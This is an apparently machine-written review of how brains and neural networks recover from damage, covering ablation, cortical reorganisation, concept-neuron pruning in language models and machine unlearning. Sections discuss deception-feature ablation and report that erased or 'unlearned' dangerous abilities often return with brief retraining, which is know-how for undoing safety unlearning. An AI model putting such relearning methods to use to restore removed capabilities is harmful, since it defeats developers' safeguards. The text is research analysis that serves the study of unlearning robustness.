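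Experimenters can increase units' activity as well as suppress it. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in a network's vision encoder selectively impaired face recognition. Driving 15% of the face-selective units toward "face" made the network report a face for nearly every image. As with the "ski resort" units, the two interventions together are better evidence than suppression alone.

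Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities rely on separate systems. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut damaged a network that had learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage to another set impaired its reading of concrete words more, yet the network used both sets for both kinds of word. Plaut and Behrmann (2011) used another simulation to argue that general constraints on learning make regions of the visual brain partly specialized without making them self-contained modules.

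Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the logic on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors. They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. A little under half made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and some of the rest stopped only one.

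Each of these transistors belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might call one a Donkey Kong transistor. The ablation correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but it doesn't establish that the transistor's function is specific to the game. A chip is an unusually harsh test of this inference, because its designers built it with little redundancy and training did not shape its parts around the games. But the inference is just as uncertain for a filter whose removal hurts face recognition.

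Damage can also have less effect than a wiring diagram suggests. *The face-processing network is resilient to focal resection of human visual cortex* describes a patient, S.P., whose treatment required removing part of the right occipital cortex, including an early face-selective area. Brain scans one month and eight months after surgery showed that the face areas further along were stable in layout and selectivity. Those areas probably receive input by other routes as well, since the loss should have harmed them if face processing ran through a strict chain.

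### Early networks that relearned after damage

Researchers began damaging small networks in the 1980s to explain the effects of brain damage in patients. In *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) trained a network to link 20 written words to their meanings, then damaged it, for example by adding random noise to its weights. The network relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. When they retrained it on only 18 of the words, it also improved on the other two.

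Both results occur because words in such a network share many of the same weights, and the damage leaves those weights fairly close to a solution that worked for all 20 words. Corrections that help the 18 practiced words also push the shared weights back toward that solution, so the other two words improve as well. Fast recovery is therefore not evidence that the network had a spare copy of what it lost or built the lost features somewhere new, since the old solution may be the nearest one.

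*Lesioning an Attractor Network* (Hinton and Shallice, 1991) models deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. Patients may read "bed" as "cot", an error of meaning, but they also confuse words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot". This combination had seemed to require damage in two places. Hinton and Shallice trained a network on 40 words, with feedback connections that pulled a roughly correct meaning toward the nearest one it had learned. Damage almost anywhere in the network then produced both kinds of error. The errors therefore help explain how the network computes meanings but give very little evidence of where it was damaged.

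The location of the damage did affect relearning. In *Relearning After Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1996), Plaut found that retraining on some words also helped many untrained ones when the damage was close to the units that represented meaning, but hardly helped them when it was close to the letter units. Words with similar meanings need similar corrections near the meaning units, whereas a word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning. Plaut also found that retraining on unusual members of a category helped the untrained words more than retraining on typical ones, which suggested a strategy for speech therapy.

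These networks had at most a few hundred units and are not realistic models of brains. But they show that a network can recover quickly, and regain abilities that nobody retrained, without any function moving to a new location.

### Do functions move in damaged brains?

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reviewed the classic evidence and concluded that other body parts do not take over the brain area of a lost one. Many textbooks describe the brain as more flexible than this. They say, for instance, that when a monkey loses a finger, neighboring fingers take over its part of the brain's touch map. Makin and Krakauer count a change as reorganization only if an area receives a new kind of input (or produces a new output), the area performs a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain, and the rest of the brain uses the result to guide behavior.

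This test is stricter than the three conditions for relocation. A filter that starts to detect dog heads would meet those conditions even if it used the same kind of computation as before. But both tests require a record from before the damage, and much of Makin and Krakauer's argument is that the "new" responses already existed then.

One of their examples is a study of mice in which a small stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for a single whisker. If neighboring cells had taken over, more of them should have responded to that whisker afterwards, but the researchers found no increase. Some neighboring cells had responded to the whisker all along, and their responses grew stronger when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on the remaining one.

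The way researchers draw cortical maps can also create the appearance of a takeover. They usually assign each spot in the cortex to whichever body part activates it most. After an amputation they can't touch the missing finger, so they assign its territory to whichever body part activates it second most. Makin and Krakauer describe a brain-imaging study in which researchers numbed one finger with a nerve block, and the neighboring fingers seemed to take over its territory. But the researchers got a statistically identical map from scans taken before the block, just by leaving that finger out of the comparison. Labeling a network's units by their best match carries a similar risk.

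In discussing recovery from stroke, Makin and Krakauer rely most on double-lesion experiments, which resemble removing backup heads after removing the name movers. Two monkeys lost the entire hand region of the primary motor cortex and had recovered substantially after about four months. Researchers then temporarily silenced the rest of the primary motor cortex. If that tissue had taken over control of the hand, the deficit should have returned, but it did not. The deficit returned only after damage to premotor areas, which already have hand representations in healthy monkeys. This suggests that the recovery used an existing route rather than a new one.

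Children who lose language areas in the left hemisphere to a stroke around the time of birth sometimes develop normal language using the matching areas on the right, which seems to be a better case for relocation. Makin and Krakauer reply that those right-hemisphere areas are already active during language tasks in most people, though less strongly. Being young also doesn't guarantee recovery. Liu and Behrmann (2017) reviewed children with visual deficits after brain damage and found that most recovered only to a limited extent.

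### Amputation and blindness

Most studies of amputation compared amputees with other people, so they had no record from before the loss. Schone, Maimon Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Cortical Body Maps Before and After Arm Amputation*, scanned three adults before a planned arm amputation and again afterwards, for up to five years in one case. During the scans, they moved their fingers and lips, and after surgery they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand.

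The maps hardly changed. A program trained on the earlier scans to recognize finger movements could identify attempted movements of the missing fingers, with 67% to 90% accuracy at each participant's last scan. Contrary to the takeover account, activity from the lips did not spread into the hand region.

The study followed only three people, but comparing each person with their own earlier scans makes the result much stronger than the sample size suggests. Two objections to its scope are more serious. Ben Godde, a neuroscientist interviewed in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025), points out that attempting a movement activates the map from within the brain. A map that researchers draw by touching the skin, as in the monkey experiments, might still change. Godde adds that the participants' injuries could have altered their maps before the first scan. Tamar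 Makin, who led the study, answers that moving the lips also stimulates touch receptors, and that the lip map stayed where it was.

Another neuroscientist, Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025) that the surgeons had attached the severed nerves to other muscles, so the hand region still received signals. A spinal cord injury that cuts off those signals completely would be a harder test. An older paper, *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics*, found that after surgeons rerouted an elbow muscle to give paralyzed patients a grip, the muscle's representation in the brain's map shifted toward the hand area. The paper treats this only as an indication because it had so few patients.

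People who are blind from birth are harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Their visual cortex responds during language and arithmetic, which have little in common with vision. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, take this as evidence that young cortex can develop very different functions depending on experience. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three strict criteria as reasonable but doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain all the data. A general increase in sensitivity to sound would not explain why the visual cortex of blind people responds more to grammatically complex sentences than to simple ones, or why its activity rises with the difficulty of arithmetic problems.

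These findings lack good causal evidence. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer caution that the effects of stimulation spread beyond the target, so the experiment doesn't show that the visual cortex itself was processing the Braille.

*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared the brain activity of 475 infants with that of 30 blind and 50 sighted adults. In the infants, activity in the secondary visual areas was more closely coupled with the prefrontal cortex than with the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults show the same pattern, while sighted adults show the opposite. So at least part of what looks like reorganization in blindness may be the starting condition, which sight normally changes. This would support Makin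 and Krakauer, because the connection isn't new, but also their opponents, because experience would then help to decide what the area does.

The evidence against wholesale takeovers of brain regions in adults now seems fairly strong, especially in the touch and motor maps, but the question is still open for people born blind.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

In both brains and artificial networks, much of what looks like a function moving is an existing part becoming more important. The right-hemisphere language areas and the backup name movers are both examples, and the filters that still identified 30% of faces before retraining may be another.

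The comparison with brains is weak when it comes to retraining. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 receives the outputs of all the filters in the layer before it, so any of them could learn to detect what a lost filter detected without any change in wiring. A region of cortex has its own inputs and outputs, and Makin and Krakauer argue that these largely determine what it can compute. Whether the cortex has the flexibility that VGG16 has by design is disputed, and the network's recovery can't settle the question. Miao and Dobs caution that this capacity may diminish as a brain develops. They also retrained their network on large sets of labeled images, which patients don't receive as therapy.

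Barrett and colleagues describe an animal experiment that shows how existing structure can limit relearning. Animals controlled a device through electrodes that recorded their brain activity, and the researchers then changed how the device translated that activity into movement. The animals adapted when the new translation required combinations of activity within their existing range, but not otherwise. A fairer test of the analogy would impose comparable limits on a network, for example by letting each unit connect only to its neighbors, before damaging and retraining it.

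Network units also match brain regions only loosely. *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* compared responses to 515 images. The median correlation was 0.71 between different people's category-selective brain regions and 0.56 between network units and brain regions. Timing differs as well. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) reports that face cells in macaques respond to any object at first and then rapidly switch to faces alone. A filter in a network like VGG16 responds once to each image, so silencing it can't show whether a cell matters in the early phase, the late one or both.

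Finally, ablation is a crude model of injury. In *Built to Last*, Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018) simulated the part of a moth's nervous system that handles smell. They modeled the injuries on swellings that form along damaged nerve fibers and block some of the signals passing through, so an injured neuron could still transmit a weakened signal. These injuries affected downstream neurons differently from simple ablation, and they conclude that ablation may be a poor substitute for natural injury in some neural systems. Both kinds of damage were simulated, so the comparison doesn't establish how injured moths behave.

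The model also recovered through learning. After retraining with five puffs of an odor, the output neurons regained their full response on average if damage to the antennae was below 25%. For damage to connections deeper in the system, the limit was about 8%. That limit rose to about 30% when Delahunt and colleagues added many inhibitory neurons alongside the excitatory ones. An injury that weakens both kinds removes some of the inhibition along with some of the signal, and the two losses partly cancel. But these models also had more background noise relative to the signal.

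Quantization is closer to this kind of injury than to ablation, because it distorts many signals without silencing any unit. Slightly disturbing many units is therefore a better test of how a network will tolerate 4-bit weights than removing a few units entirely.

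## Language models retrained after losing concept neurons or circuits

Miao and Dobs showed that a classifier can relearn faces without its face filters, but they did not identify which filters took over. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for the replacements in language models. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, they conclude that a deleted concept reappears in earlier layers, in neurons that already represented something similar.

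### Deleting the place-name neurons

Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They first trained each model for three epochs on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places, organizations and other things in a text.

To find the neurons for place names, they used text in which each word carries a concept label. With only two groups of words, the score for each neuron comes down to

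score = |average activation on place names − average activation on other words|

A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7. A neuron that averages 20 on place names and 18 on other words scores 2 and ranks higher, even if its activations vary too much to be of much use in identifying any single word as a place name. The top of the ranking may therefore include neurons that are there only because they are very active.

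The researchers ranked all neurons by this score, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task for eight epochs. Along the way they measured two things:

- Saliency is a neuron's position in a newly computed ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top 100 neurons score 1.0, the next 100 slightly less, and so on.
- Similarity compares what a neuron responds to before and after. The researchers took the five words that activated it most in each model, converted them to word vectors and computed the cosine between the two averages. They treated a value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

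Task performance recovered quickly. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the names marked by the model that are correct with the share of all names in the text that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half for place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half for place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
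| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

These scores cover all kinds of names, so DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability to recognize the names of people and organizations as well as places.

Individual neurons provide the most concrete evidence of a takeover. Neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT, originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining its top five included "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues describe this as a blend of the old concept and the new one. The example isn't very clear, because the final list contains no place names and the neuron already responded to "Egyptian" before retraining. Neuron 4983 is more convincing, because its top words were originally surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Peterson",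 and after two epochs they included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague".

### Did the concept move to earlier layers?

Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT, layer 6, had the largest share of salient neurons (those scoring above 0.5). After retraining, layer 4 had the largest share. This shift is the main evidence for the claim about earlier layers.

However, saliency is a relative rank, so about half of all neurons score above 0.5 even in a model that has no information about places. In one additional experiment, Lo and colleagues pruned neurons for the United States, Mexico and Canada, then looked for the broader concept "North America" in the retrained model. They took average scores between 0.45 and 0.65 in most layers as a modest recovery, although the average position in any ranking is 0.5.

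Pruning also changes the number of neurons in each layer. The ranking put many layer 6 neurons in the top half, so pruning removed most of that layer. The third column below shows estimates of how many neurons remained, assuming each layer started with 768, as the paper's numbering implies. Layer 0 is the word embeddings, which come before the first full layer.

| DistilBERT layer | Share of salient neurons before pruning | Share of surviving neurons | Share of salient neurons after retraining |
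|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 16.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 18.2% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 15.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

If the surviving neurons had become salient at random, layer 6 would have had 6.5% of the salient neurons after retraining, but it had 9.0%. Layer 5 exceeded its expected share by even more. The later layers still had the highest proportion of salient neurons among their surviving neurons, which agrees with the finding that layers 5 and 6 kept the highest average saliency. The paper describes its percentages as adjusted for the number of surviving neurons, but each column adds up to 100%, so they look like unadjusted shares.

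The individual neurons show the same pattern. Lo and colleagues list the words that most activate five of the most salient neurons after two epochs, including neuron 4983. Judging by their numbers, four of these neurons are in layer 6 and one is in layer 5.

Results from the other models are inconclusive. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of salient neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, so the concept can't simply have moved toward earlier layers. For DistilGPT2, the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of the intact model's salient neurons in layer 6, the last layer: 25.8% in one table and 7.0% in another. After targeted pruning and retraining, the share was 7.8%. The concept therefore largely left the last layer if the first figure is right, but hardly moved if the second is.

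### Did the deleted neurons stay deleted?

Relocation requires the old neurons to stay out of use, but the paper describes setting their weights to zero only once and doesn't mention holding them there. Whether retraining can reactivate such a neuron depends on which weights are zero. If only the incoming weights are zero, training can still use the outgoing weights to calculate how a change in the neuron would affect the error, and so build new incoming weights. If both sets are zero, training has no such information and the neuron stays inactive.

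The DistilGPT2 results suggest that many of the deleted neurons became active again after retraining. Layer 0 had at most 1% of the salient neurons both before pruning and after retraining, so nearly all of its 768 neurons must have survived pruning and still ranked in the bottom half at the end. That leaves only about 1,950 other survivors to fill a top half of about 2,700 places, so roughly 700 places must have gone to neurons that pruning was supposed to have removed. Unless the table is wrong, part of the concept may have returned to its original location.

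If the deleted neurons did stay silent in the other experiments, they would fill the bottom half of the ranking, and the survivors would average 0.75 whatever they had learned. When Lo and colleagues removed person names from DistilBERT, the averages for layers 3 to 6 after retraining were between 0.76 and 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the highest layer before pruning. Much of this increase could come from the way neurons are ranked rather than from what they learned in retraining.

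### The random control

In DistilGPT2, random pruning lowered F1 by 0.224, while pruning the neurons ranked most important for the task lowered it by 0.049. Targeted pruning should have done more harm, so the ranking evidently missed the neurons that mattered most in this model. Lo and colleagues see the faster recovery after targeted pruning as a special response to losing concept neurons, but DistilGPT2 had lost much less performance than it did after random pruning, so it had less to recover. They report no random control for DistilBERT, where targeted pruning severely reduced performance, so losing any half of the neurons might have had the same effect.

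*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) selects neurons whose activations vary with a target concept and trains a router to turn them down. Choosing the same number of neurons at random from the same layers left the models almost unchanged. Matching the layers makes this a better control because neurons in different layers can differ greatly in importance.

### Did similar neurons take over?

In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency for place names after retraining also tended to have high similarity, which would fit the idea that related neurons take over first. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had high similarity regardless of saliency, so similarity didn't distinguish the neurons that took over.

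The person-name experiment fits even less well. After eight epochs, layer 6 had the highest average saliency but an average similarity of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for layer 5 and 0.93 for layer 0. On average, the most salient layer had changed the most in what it responded to, although saliency and similarity may still be related within layers.

Lo and colleagues caution that the precise relationship is unclear and that the data show only a tendency. In the published version, they also narrowed the abstract to named entity recognition and changed "demonstrates" to "suggest" in the claim that neurons can blend old and new concepts.

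Neuron 4983 may be a real case of relocation. Its five top words changed from surnames to mostly places, though five words are too few to show that it didn't respond to places before. The researchers did not ablate it in the retrained model, so the third condition for relocation is untested for this neuron, as it is for every other neuron in the study.

### Retraining with the damaged parts frozen

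In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged a language model, mainly to simulate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. The model, OLMoE, has 16 layers, each with 64 small subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router selects eight experts per layer. The researchers overwrote the weights of some experts with random values, froze them so that lost abilities could not return there, and retrained only the intact experts.

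They first damaged each expert separately to see which ones mattered for grammar and which for meaning. Damaging a single expert lowered accuracy on a grammar test in 1,020 of 1,024 cases, but the largest drop was only 3.5 percentage points. They then damaged the most important experts together, leaving out a few that mattered for both abilities.

| Ability | Intact | Damaged | Retrained on everyday dialogues | Retrained on the test's own type of data |
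|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (accuracy; guessing scores 50%) | 75.4% | 57.4% | 65.4% | 98.9% |
| Meaning (correlation with human ratings) | 0.569 | 0.089 | 0.210 | 0.619 |

Retraining on everyday dialogues restored about 44% of the lost grammar score and 25% of the lost meaning score. Since the damaged experts could not change, this improvement must come from changes in the intact ones. The intact experts did not necessarily take over the lost features, because the damaged experts still produced random output and the intact ones may partly have learned to counteract it. The study also didn't track which experts changed their function.

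The last column probably reflects new learning, because both scores are higher than those of the intact model, which had no comparable training on the tests. A fair comparison would give an undamaged model the same training.

### Corrupting a circuit and training it back

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, changed a circuit's behavior without deleting anything. They studied GPT-2 small on the IOI task, in which the model completes the Mary-and-John sentences, because earlier researchers had mapped the attention heads it uses to do this.

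Researchers trained a language model on 6,360 sentences with systematic errors. In one version, the final name repeated the subject, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average margin in favor of the right name fell from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. In another version, the final name was a random name that appeared nowhere else in the sentence. In one example after three epochs, the model gave "Mary" a logit of 21.70 and the unrelated name "Elizabeth" 21.40, so it still slightly favored the right answer. A third version replaced the second mention of the subject, and the circuit hardly changed.

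Most of the changes were in heads that already belonged to the circuit. In the first version, name mover 9.9 began to copy the repeated subject, and the heads that normally suppress the right name began to suppress the repeated subject instead. In the second version, the name movers could no longer copy the right name.

Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences. Performance recovered, and head 9.9 again copied the right name, more strongly than in the original model. They traced the circuits again and measured their faithfulness, the share of the whole model's margin that a circuit produces by itself. The new circuits scored 95% and 96%, compared with 87% for the circuit originally found in GPT-2 small.

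A high score doesn't by itself mean the old circuit came back, because it compares the new circuit with the retrained model. An entirely different set of heads could also score 95%. The better evidence is that particular heads regained their old behavior. The researchers don't quantify the overlap between the old and new circuits, and their diagrams include some new heads.

Training on the task also adds heads to an undamaged model's circuit, so those new heads aren't necessarily replacements. When Chhabra and colleagues trained an undamaged model on correct sentences, its circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100. Backup head 10.10 began to work like a name mover after three epochs, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

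The pattern was similar for a task about years. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability of later years minus the total probability of earlier ones. It was −97% after three epochs of training on reversed examples and 94% after three epochs of retraining on correct ones. Head 9.1, which attends to the starting year, dropped out of the circuit during the corruption and returned during the repair. The MLP layer that had begun to favor earlier years also switched back.

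The apparent contradiction with Lo and colleagues may come from the very different kinds of damage. Deleting a neuron destroys what its weights contained, whereas corrupting a circuit by training leaves every head in place, and each head may keep most of what it had learned. Head 9.9 could still find a name in the sentence and copy it, although it chose the wrong one, so retraining only had to redirect it. The experiment shows that heads can regain their roles if they are still present, but it did not test what would happen if they were removed.

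### Where erased knowledge returns

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how lost concepts return in much simpler networks. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, they trained two-layer networks to recognize logical formulas made of several clauses. A clause might be "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and the formula is true if at least one clause is. They treated each clause as a concept because the first layer's weights show which neurons detect it.

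They then made the networks stop recognizing one clause while still recognizing the others, using three methods:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on examples of the clause, so that the error rises.
- The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause.

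The first two methods barely changed how the weights encoded the clause. The cosine distance between the old and new weight patterns was at most 0.017, where 0 means an identical direction. With distillation, the distance was about 1, so the new network's encoding was unrelated to the old one.

The next table shows the median number of retraining epochs before the network recognized 80% of the examples of the erased clause. The medians include only runs that reached 80% within 60 epochs.

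| Erasure method | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 17 | No run succeeded | No run succeeded |

After either gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the clause could come back even when the retraining data contained no examples of it. The network can't have relearned it from scratch in those runs, so some of the old knowledge must have survived.

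To find out how it came back, Kodama and colleagues compared two changes in the weights. One leads from the erased network to the original, and the other from the erased network to the retrained one. They then calculated

parallel fraction = size of the retraining change along the line back to the original / total size of the retraining change

Suppose undoing the erasure requires changing two weights by +3 and +4. If retraining changes them by +0.6 and +0.8, the parallel fraction is 1. If it changes them by +0.8 and −0.6, the fraction is 0. Random changes to four weights would average about 0.42. In the experiments, the averages for the task-vector method ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, even after retraining on unrelated clauses, and results for gradient ascent were similar. Retraining therefore moved the weights along the same line as the erasure and restored the original encoding rather than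 building a new one.

Distillation is the exception because the new network had no old encoding to return to. It could learn the clause from examples of that clause alone, but not when the data also included the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new network's encoding leaves little room for an additional clause.

These networks are tiny and the researchers could read their weights, so the result may not carry over to large language models, though coarser measurements suggest something similar there. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used several training methods to make Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter language model, forget selected texts. One method lowered accuracy on those texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single training pass over the texts then brought accuracy back to about 77%.

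The internal representations had stayed largely intact despite the drop in accuracy, but only when the forgetting was mild. After many rounds of aggressive unlearning, some models lost both the target knowledge and their general abilities, and brief retraining restored neither. The study compared whole patterns of activation, so it doesn't show whether particular neurons resumed their old roles.

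Swapping layers between models tests more directly where a trace of lost learning remains. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another. After one model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 training steps, about the same as with meaningless audio. Models that had lost their first language still relearned it 14% faster than models learning it for the first time. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never heard the first language. The trace was therefore in the early layers, which process basic sound patterns.

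### Ten rounds of ablation

One round of ablation may not exhaust a network's alternative ways of producing a behavior, so Kapelko (2025) repeatedly removed features linked to deception from DistilGPT-2 in *Cyclic Ablation*. Deception here means only giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one. Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find features in two layers that were more active on 1,000 false statements than on 1,000 true ones. Each cycle removed up to 50 of these features, then retrained the model on the false statements for five epochs.

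In all ten cycles, the deception score fell after removal and recovered during retraining. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that the concept is spread across the network and entangled with general language ability.

The evidence for this is thin. Retraining on the targeted behavior should bring it back whether the model recovers old features or learns new ones. The score also measures how strongly features respond to false statements, not how often the model gives false answers. Kapelko acknowledges that the experiment lacked a control that removed random features. A control with retraining but no removal would be just as useful, because perplexity rose mainly during retraining. Training repeatedly on a narrow set of false statements could have caused much of the decline.

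The study contains one hint about where the function may have gone. The deception score was misleadingly low at first because the retrained model could shift the function back onto features that Kapelko had already counted as removed. Kapelko then excluded those features from the score. If the function had moved back onto them, it would have returned to old features rather than relocated to new ones.

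### Deletion is not permanent removal

Lo and colleagues asked whether developers can make a model safer by deleting the neurons behind an unwanted concept. Deletion offers little protection against retraining, even if it isn't clear where the concept went in their experiments. DistilBERT regained nearly all of its performance in two epochs. Anyone who can train a model's weights could try to restore a deleted dangerous ability in the same way.

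A concept sometimes survives ablation without any retraining. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could still draw dogs after all 14 neurons identified for "Dog" were switched off. Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also affected unrelated concepts.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that training a model to forget tends to produce neurons that suppress the target knowledge, while the neurons that held it remain intact. Testing the model only with questions would miss the remaining knowledge, because the model no longer gives the answer.

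If the retraining data contain the deleted concept, the model may learn it again from scratch. The retraining data in the study by Lo and colleagues were full of place names, so fast recovery alone can't show that anything had survived the pruning. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining a model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and testing it on others that can't be guessed from the first set. If the model can then answer correctly about the others, the information must still have been in the weights.

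The wording of the retraining data can also affect whether a model recovers forgotten information. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models regained forgotten answers after training on similarly phrased sentences about other people or things, but not after training on the same entities in a different format. A developer who tests only by retraining on texts about the forgotten topic could therefore wrongly conclude that the information is gone.

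Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much knowledge a network retains, because knowledge that is strongly suppressed rather than lost can also be slow to relearn. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, then on a version without some of its rules. The longer the second phase lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning from a random start, because training first had to undo the suppression.

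Removing a concept may be easier if developers decide in advance where the network should represent it. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) ties a concept to chosen dimensions during training, so that deleting those dimensions later eliminates their contribution to the output. According to the paper, the deleted concept should still leave a detectable trace in the remaining dimensions.

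## Why a feature returns to the same unit or appears in another

The retraining experiments used different networks, tasks and kinds of damage, but they all used some form of gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how much changing it would reduce the error. In a simple enough network, we can use this rule to predict exactly which units will take over a missing feature.

### The gradient in a linear network

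Consider a network with one hidden layer of linear units, which skip the usual nonlinear function. Unit i has incoming weights w_i and an outgoing weight a_i, and the network's output is

f(x) = Σ a_i (w_i · x)

The correct output is u · x. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and each have mean 0 and variance 1. Theorists often use this setup because they can solve it; *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) is a recent example. Half the average squared error is then ‖r‖²/2, where

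r = Σ a_i w_i − u

The vector r is what the network computes minus what it should compute, so −r is whatever is missing. The gradients are

gradient for w_i = a_i r

gradient for a_i = w_i · r

Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient. A unit's incoming weights therefore adapt to the missing feature faster if its outgoing weights are strong, and its outgoing weights change faster if its incoming weights already align with the feature.

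Suppose an experimenter removes the only unit that carried a feature d. Two units remain, with outgoing weights 2 and 1, and retraining changes only the incoming weights. At each step, the first unit's incoming weights gain twice as much of d as the second's. The outgoing weights multiply these gains by 2 and 1, so the units' contributions to the output grow in a ratio of 4 to 1. The error reaches zero when the two contributions add up to the whole feature.

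| | Survivor 1 | Survivor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 1 |
| Amount of d learned by the incoming weights | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Share of the missing feature supplied | 80% | 20% |

In general, each survivor's share is a_i² divided by the sum of a_j² over all survivors. If neither survivor carried d before, both now meet the three conditions for relocation, but neither alone has replaced the lost unit.

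If training also changes the outgoing weights, a unit's existing alignment with d matters too. Let d have length 1, and let c_i be the amount of d already in unit i's incoming weights. The unit's contribution to d then starts to grow in proportion to a_i² + c_i². If two surviving units both have outgoing weights of 1, the contribution of one with c = 2 starts growing five times as fast as that of one with c = 0. This could explain why neurons with related concepts might take over first, as Lo and colleagues proposed for language models. But a larger outgoing weight also amplifies everything else the unit detects, which can cause new errors that training must then correct.

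Once the error is zero, all the gradients are zero too, so further training will not move the feature back to its old unit or concentrate it in a single unit.

The 80/20 split applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. With Adam, the incoming weights of both surviving units would change at about the same speed, so their shares would be closer to 67% and 33%.

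### What changes with nonlinear units

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A ReLU unit's incoming weights get a gradient only from inputs that activate the unit. A surviving unit that is inactive on every dog picture gets no gradient from those pictures, however large its outgoing weight. The shares therefore also depend on which inputs activate each unit, and there is usually no simple formula for them.

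In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) solved a special case in which a ReLU network learns a linear target from random inputs, starting from very small weights. Early in training, when the network's output is close to zero, the ReLU halves the average gradient for the incoming weights, regardless of their direction. Each neuron turns toward the target direction or its opposite, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight. The neurons grow large enough to fit the target only after they have turned.

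Among neurons with the same sign, the final shares are nearly proportional to G², where

G = (|a| + c) / 2

Here a is the neuron's starting outgoing weight, and c is how far its starting incoming weights point in the direction it will take. If two neurons start with |a| = 1 but have c = 0.5 and c = −0.5, their G values are 0.75 and 0.25, so their final shares are 90% and 10%. In 60 training runs with 4, 16 or 64 neurons, the correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at every width.

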